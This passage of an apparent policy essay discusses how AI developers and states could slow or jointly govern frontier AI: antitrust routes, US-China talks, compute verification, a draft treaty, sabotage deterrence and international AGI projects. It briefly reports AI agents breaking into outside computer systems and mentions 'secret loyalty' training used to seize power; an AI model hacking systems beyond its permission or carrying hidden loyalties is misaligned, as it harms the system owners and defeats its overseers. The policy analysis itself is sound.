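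Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. Regulators have also pursued competitors for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. In both carmaker cases the technology protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back technology they considered dangerous. A judge might still treat this as rivals agreeing not to improve their products.

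Companies have several ways around this:

| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | Each company decides for itself and may publish its reasons | Rivals may not follow |
| Lobby together for a law | Competitors may jointly ask for rules, and then obey them | Congress and the president have to act |
| Ask the Justice Department for a review letter | The department says whether it intends to sue | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
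| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies get a defence against antitrust claims | The government has to approve and supervise it |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Companies may agree on named safety limits | Foreign authorities may still object |

The Defense Production Act is the fastest route that would allow a real agreement, and the government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But it requires an administration that wants the companies to slow down, and Trump has promised not to stifle AI. Shared safety standards are less legally risky than an agreed delay, because courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that developers could adopt individually. That would help in court only if they decided separately, and a private call between chief executives to settle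 the number would remove that protection.

An antitrust exemption would need limits, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to train models could use the same meetings to discuss prices or which customers to serve. Congress could restrict the exemption to written safety limits, require an official to attend the meetings, and make it expire after a year or two.

### The objections of Sacks and Karpf

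David Sacks thinks a slowdown would help America's adversaries, and that companies that believe in one should start without waiting for the government. His first point is partly supported, since a joint slowdown would reduce America's lead, but the companies can end it before the lead is gone. His second point is fair for measures a company can take alone, such as delaying a training run or admitting evaluators. It doesn't work for a limit that companies set together, because the government he advised could prosecute them for agreeing to it.

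His suspicion of regulatory capture is more plausible for some measures than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than they cost Anthropic. But a cap on capability stops the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up.

Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's fears come second to his commercial ambitions. Someone who agrees with Karpf has little reason to trust a speed chosen by the companies, and good reason to want one set by law and checked by outsiders. The same objection applies to Pachocki's current proposal, because each company would score itself on its own code. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he would not be reassured if every rival copied them.

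### Progress since September

Companies have kept releasing stronger models since Amodei's first essay. Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, now its strongest public model, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores that Kaplan published on Anthropic's capability index also show what the company was keeping back. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and the unreleased models compare with it as follows:

| | August | September | November |
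|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | 175.8 | 181.8 | 186.3 |
| Difference from Fable 5.2 | −3.6 | +2.4 | +6.9 |

The unreleased models' scores rose 10.5 points between August and November, including 4.5 points after September. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they show that Anthropic kept improving its models after Amodei called for pacing. Kaplan confirmed that the company is using the strongest of these models internally, where it can help build the next one.

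OpenAI's leaders say the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". By November it nevertheless had an unreleased model at 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. METR's measurements, which Cornelißen cites, also show no slowdown. The length of task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's training delay began too late to affect any of these figures. If the delay has slowed Anthropic's progress, the effect should first appear in the scores of models the company trains in 2027.

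## How rival states could agree, or stop each other

A slowdown by American companies can last only as long as their lead over China, unless Chinese developers slow down too. The two governments discussed AI risks several times in 2026, but neither has offered to limit how fast its own developers go.

### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Economic officials had already met in New York to discuss sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost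 identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

The channel could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could correct the mistake. But Washington would first have to know what had happened, and OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to identify its own agents. The other side would also have to answer, and China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

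The US-China incident channel probably wouldn't reveal a model that might become AGI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident, and a model that has harmed nobody may not count as one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

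Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but the Chinese account doesn't mention one. A rule about military decisions would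 not limit which models either country could train. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each side says about slowing down

The American government wants to talk with China about AI but opposes international rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan). Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

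China's government is friendlier to international rules, at least in public. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi called for "international consensus" to guide AI (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). Some Chinese officials also take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and China's cybersecurity standards committee included it in a September 2025 list of AI risks. But China could want international rules, or a bigger part in writing them, without wanting to slow AI development.

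The clearest Chinese reply to American calls to slow frontier AI research came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong, where Gao Wen said, "Development is paramount." Gao runs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, but he doesn't speak for the government. He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. The state news agency's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), left out the argument over slowing down and quoted speakers who wanted clearer laws and technical standards.

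Chinese developers have shown little interest in a slowdown. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the company was aiming for superintelligence. Chinese state media treat American calls for a slowdown as a commercial or political trick. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that American companies were still buying computing power and releasing models, and argued that they wanted to protect their dominance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

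Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The Chinese government could see this as a request to accept second place permanently. In the race models, the side that is behind sometimes agrees to hold back only if the leader gives it something in return, and no American official has publicly offered China anything for slowing down.

### What inspectors would have to check

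Neither government would take the other's word that it had slowed down, and history supports their caution. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. An AI agreement would therefore need several independent kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How inspectors could check it | How a state could cheat |
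|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register each one at the factory and count them on site | Smuggle chips, or hide some it already has |
| Data centres | Compare satellite images with a declared list, then visit | Use small or underground sites |
| Electricity | Read grid records and look for waste heat | Use private generators, or share a factory's supply |
| Training runs | Check the chips' logs against the developer's records | Fake the logs, or disguise training as ordinary use |
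| Research | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Give the work to a small, loyal team |

Chips are the best place to start because advanced AI chips come from very few factories, mostly in Taiwan, and making the most advanced chips requires machines that only one Dutch company makes. But China now makes AI chips too, so inspectors would have to visit its factories. They would also have to find chips that companies bought before any register existed. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

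Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are doing without learning the developer's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps full records of its training runs. Inspectors pick some chips at random, then repeat a short stretch of the recorded training on computers that both sides trust. If the result doesn't match the fingerprint, the developer has lied. If a company uses 1% of the chips in a data centre for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips.

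Sampling can't find a site that nobody declared, so the time a cheater needs is also important. The figures below assume H100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, running at about 40% of their top speed:

| Chips | Electricity | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
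| 1 million | 1.4 gigawatts | 42 minutes | 3 days |

A state could probably hide a secret site with 10,000 chips, which uses about as much power as 12,000 American homes. The site would take most of a year to perform 10^26 operations, so inspectors would have some time to find it. A country that openly abandoned the agreement could perform the same number of operations in three days in a declared data centre with a million chips. Inspectors would see this immediately, but the other side would have almost no time to respond. An agreement therefore has to limit how much computing power each country keeps ready, as well as have inspectors search for secret sites.

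### What is hard to see

Satellite images can't show improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 64 times as many. Researchers can test many ideas in small experiments, remember what they learn, and use it at another laboratory.

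Developers can also spread the work over many sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations. That training run was tiny by frontier standards, but reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because many copies of a model can run tasks separately and send back only the results.

A company's internal use of its own model may be the hardest activity to detect, because a chip runs the same model whether an agent is answering a customer or designing the model's successor. An agreement that limited only training would not cover this use. Inspectors would need the kind of access inside companies that embedded evaluators have, but they would be working partly for a foreign government.

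### A draft treaty from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a complete draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop the development of more capable general AI until it could safely resume, but would let people keep using safe existing AI.

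| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are very strict. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Even training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the draft would allow.

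Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and move it to a monitored site. A smaller group would need five years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would also watch chip factories, track new chips to their destinations and check what large groups of chips were being used for. If a country's intelligence suggested a secret site elsewhere, inspectors could demand to visit it.

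The draft would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. To enforce this, inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors inside some organisations.

Penalties would normally start with trade sanctions, travel bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time to try them, a member of the agreement could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centre, even if the project was in a country that had never joined.

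### Objections to the treaty and replies

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, but argue that the details are worth working out now. If a serious accident changed governments' minds, they might have only weeks to negotiate, and they would do better starting from a tested draft.

A second objection is that one side would cheat. The draft's thresholds are low partly for this reason. A large secret project would have to hide thousands of chips, their power supply and its staff, and somebody would probably talk. Still, the ban on research relies heavily on informers and interviews, and better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a cheater needed. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computers.

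The ban on research would also restrict scientific freedom, and governments could use the register of researchers and chips to watch people they disliked. Supporters can point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but AI research has many more harmless uses and far more people do it.

Others would object to losing AI's benefits, such as new medicines. Letting people use existing models partly answers this objection, but it has also become a weakness, because the models of late 2026 are much better at AI research than those of November 2025. A country could obey every limit on training while its AI agents looked for forbidden improvements. Scher and colleagues warned that advances in AI could make their draft less effective. A version signed today would probably also have to restrict what agents may work on.

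The threat of force is the most dangerous part of the treaty. It gives the treaty some power over countries that refuse to join, but a member could misread the evidence and bomb a harmless data centre. A small country might not be able to fight back, but the United States and China certainly could, so between them this last penalty amounts to a threat of war.

### Export controls

A country can also slow its rival without any agreement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's H200 is now the best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, according to Bessent (AsiaOne). But Chinese developers could still rent better chips in other countries' data centres.

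A new American rule is meant to stop this. It took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It therefore affects data centres in countries outside the dispute, and their owners have to know who their customers really are.

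US chip controls seem to be working to some extent. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that in November, Tencent said its next model would be late and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. An analyst in the article blamed the chip restrictions, though both companies may have had other problems too. A delay gives the United States time, but it doesn't make either country's models safer.

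Chinese commentators argue that more restrictions will only make China more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent partly supported this view when he said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, though he thought those were probably many years behind. If China eventually catches up, the United States will lose both its lead in chips and its power to restrict China's access to them.

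Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Chips smuggled past the controls are also harder for inspectors to count later. But the controls are the most valuable thing Washington could trade for inspections. It could sell chips in small batches, only to monitored sites, and stop if China broke the deal, though it couldn't take back the chips it had already sold.

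### The threat of sabotage

A government that couldn't slow its rival by withholding chips might threaten to damage the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the great powers are already in this position. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta.

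*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals have strong reasons to stop it, because they would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to race. The paper calls this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

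Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat of sabotage more stable. They say states should explain what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and consider letting rivals inspect them. The threat could then lead to an agreement, since inspections would be better for both sides than sabotage.

### Would the threat work?

The threatened state has to detect the model in time. It could watch a large data centre being built for years, but a model that might be AGI could come from better algorithms or tools in an existing one. Beijing knows from press reports that American companies have stronger unreleased models, but it would struggle to judge their abilities. METR was unsure about Anthropic's July models even after seeing unpublished evidence, so Chinese spies who obtained the same evidence might be unsure too.

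Both sides also need to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear test is an obvious event, but no single event separates an ordinary model from one that could become AGI. Developers can't agree on a threshold, and as Washington now uses the term, a warning not to build "super intelligence" could refer to a chatbot. A vague threat might encourage caution, but it might also lead a state to attack something its rival thought was allowed.

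An attack would then have to stop the project for long enough to matter. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq then started a secret weapons programme with far more people and money.

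An AI project could be even harder to destroy. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Chen and Gu). At one byte each, they would fit on a single portable hard drive, so a developer could keep copies all over the country. Chips are easier to destroy than these copies and take much longer to replace, so bombing the largest data centres could delay a project by many months. But a cyberattack might only set a training run back to its last saved copy. The leading country's models might also help it find and fix the flaws that an attacker planned to use.

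Finally, the threat has to be believable even though carrying it out could start a war. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China could test a bomb, and asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. Moscow wasn't interested, and the United States held back even though it was far stronger than China, which tested its bomb in October 1964. A Chinese attack on data centres in Texas would hit the home territory of a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

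Secret sabotage is a more believable threat because the attacker can deny it. But a country that doesn't know why its training run failed can't learn that it should stop. If it suspects sabotage, it may move its work underground and spread it over more sites, which would make inspections harder. The threat of sabotage therefore seems more likely to cause delays and suspicion than to prevent AGI. It may still help persuade a leading state to negotiate.

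### One week in an imagined crisis

Suppose that on a Monday Chinese intelligence steals documents from an American developer. According to these, an unreleased model now does most of the company's research, and its successor will finish training in six weeks. The documents could be accurate, exaggerated or planted. Chinese analysts put the chance that the successor would become AGI at 40%. Their government has seven main options:

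| Option | What it might achieve in a week | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | A better estimate | Less time to act |
| Contact Washington privately | An explanation, or talks | Exposing the source of the documents |
| Publish the documents | Pressure on the company from voters and other states | Panic, and demands in both countries to go faster |
| Steal the weights | A copy of the current model | Bringing home a model that may be misaligned |
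| Speed up its own project | Very little | Convincing Washington that it has to race |
| Sabotage the training run | A delay of days or months | Retaliation, or damage to the systems that contain the model |
| Bomb the data centres | A delay of many months | Nuclear war |

On Monday and Tuesday the government should look for evidence outside the documents, such as the company's electricity use or chip purchases. It should also protect its own power grid and banks, which makes sense even if the documents are fake. Stealing the weights could close most of the gap at once, but China would then have the same dangerous model and less experience controlling it.

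By Wednesday the leaders have to decide whether to call. They could use the incident channel to say they are worried about the company and ask what it is training, without revealing the documents. The American government might not know, since it doesn't routinely review internal models. If it asked the company and confirmed the story, Beijing could propose that both countries stop their largest training runs for 30 days while inspectors checked that the chips were idle. China would lose less from this than the United States, so Beijing would have to offer more, perhaps by opening its own laboratories first.

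Trump could ask the company to stop, but no American law clearly lets him order it to, so on Thursday he might only be able to promise to try. Chinese generals could take this for a delaying tactic and recommend sabotage. Suppose they think an attack has a 50% chance of delaying the successor by three months. If the successor has only a 40% chance of becoming AGI, they would be risking a war for an expected delay to AGI of 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

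On Friday, Beijing's best choice is probably to keep talking, prepare its other options without using them, and privately set a date to reconsider. It has time for this because the successor needs another five weeks of training. If its spies had found the documents two days before training ended, neither government would have had time to send an inspector, and Beijing would have had to choose between attacking and accepting the result.

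## Joining forces in one project

Rivals who don't trust each other to slow down could combine their work instead. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

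### Whether OpenAI's promise still applies

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise as part of a structure designed to give the company the right incentives. The promise's status is now doubtful. In April, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles omitted it. The charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website in June, but in a policy agenda published that month, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guided its work. A rival would struggle to enforce the promise in court, because OpenAI didn't make it to anyone in particular.

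Sam Altman has also argued against letting anyone win outright. In April he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring (Euronews). The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October he told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November essay by Altman and Greg Brockman, credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

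If the promise still binds OpenAI, Anthropic is the most obvious project for it to help. OpenAI never defined "safety-conscious" and would decide for itself whether Anthropic qualifies. It could cite Anthropic's embedded evaluators as evidence that Anthropic does, or the real systems that Anthropic's models hacked as evidence that it doesn't.

The two-year trigger is easier to test. In October 2025, OpenAI was aiming to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that the company has since backed away from this goal and now talks about people and machines working in "tandem". An AI researcher might also fall short of AGI. But anyone who still thought OpenAI was likely to meet the original date would have good reason to think AGI was within two years.

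The hardest condition to meet in OpenAI's promise to help another project is that the other project must be ahead. The leading American companies are so close together that if one has an even chance of AGI within two years, the others probably do too. Suppose Anthropic's chance is 60% and OpenAI's is 55%. Anthropic passes the even-chance threshold, but OpenAI could easily believe that it would finish first. OpenAI seems to have written the promise for a race with one clear leader, so in a close race it can find a reason not to act on it.

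### Who would control a joint project

A joint project could be a pact between companies, a national project or an international body. The three international designs in the table are the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), "Intelsat for AGI" and a laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The entries for a company pact and a national project assume ordinary contracts, because nobody has published detailed rules for either.

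| Design | Chips and weights | Votes | Who could stop the work | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pact | The company that gives way supplies chips and staff, perhaps weights | The leading company's directors | That company's chief executive or board | As the contract allows |
| National project | Companies supply both under government contracts | No separate vote; the president directs and Congress funds | The president, or Congress by withholding money | Companies refuse new contracts, unless the government compels them |
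| MAGIC | Member states equip one site; no rule for taking over companies' weights | No rule | The consortium, if it can't prove a model safe | No rule |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members invest, a contractor builds the model, and founders each hold part of the encrypted weights | By share of investment, with 52% for the United States | Leaders of any founding member, using a kill switch | No rule |
| CERN-style laboratory | States pay according to national income | One per state | The council of member states | After giving notice, at the end of a financial year |

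Companies could agree on a pact faster than governments could negotiate a treaty, but they would still face delays. American law requires companies to report a large merger and usually wait 30 days before completing it, and officials can extend the review by months or sue to block the merger. If the companies stayed separate, one company's promise to stop competing would raise the same antitrust problem as a joint slowdown. A company that lost confidence in its partner could withdraw its chips and staff, but it could not take back the methods it had already shared.

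The best-known official call for a national project is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. It proposes a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of all lower-priority ones. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but Martina and Tong (2024) noted that it had no specific investment strategy. The recommendation also does not specify who would own the weights or what test result would stop the work. The lack of a stopping rule is the more serious gap, given Katzke and Futerman's warning that a national race could end in war, loss of control or a coup.

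Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a project in more detail in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the US government to start one by 2027 or 2028. Developers, cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that no private company should control superintelligence and that only a government could keep the model's weights from Chinese spies. So far, the US government has preferred voluntary agreements that leave companies in charge.

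*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes replacing national projects with one consortium that would have a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI, at a single secure site, perhaps in Singapore. Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere else. MIRI's later draft treaty sets the same limit. The consortium's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, look for safer designs and increase capability only after proving each step safe. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

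Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to discuss whether governments would agree to this. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when a step was safe, but leaves open what happens if they disagree. The plan has also become harder to carry out, because starting again from GPT-4 would now mean giving up almost four years of progress, and companies would have to lock away much stronger models that are already in use.

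### A plan based on Intelsat

The most detailed international plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global communications satellite system.

When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had about 60% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of allies with at least another 12.5%. On some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members couldn't agree within 60 days, so that Europe couldn't block a decision permanently. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that allies accepted American dominance partly because the first agreement was temporary. The permanent one, which took effect in 1973, capped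 the American share at 40%. Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years, but satellites were less dangerous than AGI would be and had less military value.

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

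The requirement that six founders approve major decisions is essential because the United States could otherwise gain enough votes to pass them alone. The project would sell up to 23% of its shares to new members, including companies, but companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the American portion would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over the two thirds needed. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' separate approval.

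Unlocking the weights would also require six of the nine founders. One way to do this is *Shamir's secret sharing*, which hides a key in a mathematical curve and gives each founder one point on it. Any six points can reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five reveal nothing about it. This would protect a stored model from a government that wanted it for itself. It would help less once the model was running, because the chips need unlocked weights and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. The kill switches would give allies a second defence, but Forethought suspects the US government wouldn't accept them.

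The draft treaty has no rule on withdrawal. International law generally lets a state withdraw from such a treaty only if the members meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it, and the state must give 12 months' notice. A member that thought AGI was six months away would probably leave without waiting that long.

The project would also speed up AI at first. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead that would let it pause later. This makes sense only if the members would actually pause, which they might be reluctant to do after spending so much money to get ahead.

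A laboratory like CERN would be easier to join and leave. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, compared a planned €20 billion investment in AI data centres to "a CERN for AI". But shared computing power doesn't stop anyone outside the laboratory from building AGI. CERN also has to make its research results public, and the same rule would be dangerous for an AI laboratory if its results included methods for training a candidate model.

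### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. A single project would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Like a joint slowdown, it could use the whole American lead over China for safety work. But competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research. China might respond to a single Western project by combining its own projects, and a government that had created a project to beat China would find pausing politically harder.

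Security also depends on how rivals respond. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of having their model weights stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 49%. A single project would be less likely to suffer a theft, even if its greater value to spies raised its risk to 40%. But a thief would probably get a better model, because the project would have combined the companies' best work.

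The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else and would work closely with one government. Its leaders might find it easier to give a model a *secret loyalty*, hidden training that makes it serve them, and could use it to seize power. Lawmakers could require audits and wide access, but a powerful project might ignore those rules, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive.

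Forethought found it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but thought it was probably bad because of the dangers of concentrated power. That judgement depends partly on its authors' view that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Someone who put the risk at 40% might accept more concentration of power in return for fewer attempts at AGI.

Events since 2024 have weakened one part of Forethought's case, that regulation could limit the harm from racing between Western companies. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier models. The worry about government power looks stronger, however, after the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because a national project would have had no independent company that could refuse.

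Forethought thinks a single project isn't inevitable, though some people favour one because they believe it is. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, for example, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. Governments could also stop a leading project from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

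Forethought also suggests compromises between one project and several. A central project could do only pretraining and safety tests, then let several companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This is close to what Altman and Jakub Pachocki want, an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder). If governments can agree on who runs the body, this second arrangement is more attractive than a full merger, because rival companies could still expose abuse and the body could stop them all.

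Forethought's 2026 plan tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives because a coalition of democracies would be harder for one leader to capture. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put its most powerful technology under international control. In March 1946, a government committee whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026). A history by Los Alamos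 National Laboratory notes that the committee relied more on American and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams (2005)). He had added to the plan swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with all atomic bombs banned and destroyed before the controls were worked out. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union, whose participation the plan needed to work, abstained.

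Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had of success. Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan.

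### Which difficulties would return

The dispute over who goes first would almost certainly return. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States kept its bombs. Under Intelsat for AGI, China would stop frontier training while the United States held a majority of the votes. China could reasonably fear, as the Soviet Union did, that the leading country would never give up its advantage. Both sides could reduce this fear by taking small steps at the same time, such as putting equal shares of their chips under inspection, but the country with more chips would still be ahead.

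The veto would cause trouble too, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let other countries vote to punish it. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. Inspectors would again need access to secrets that each side was trying to hide from the other.

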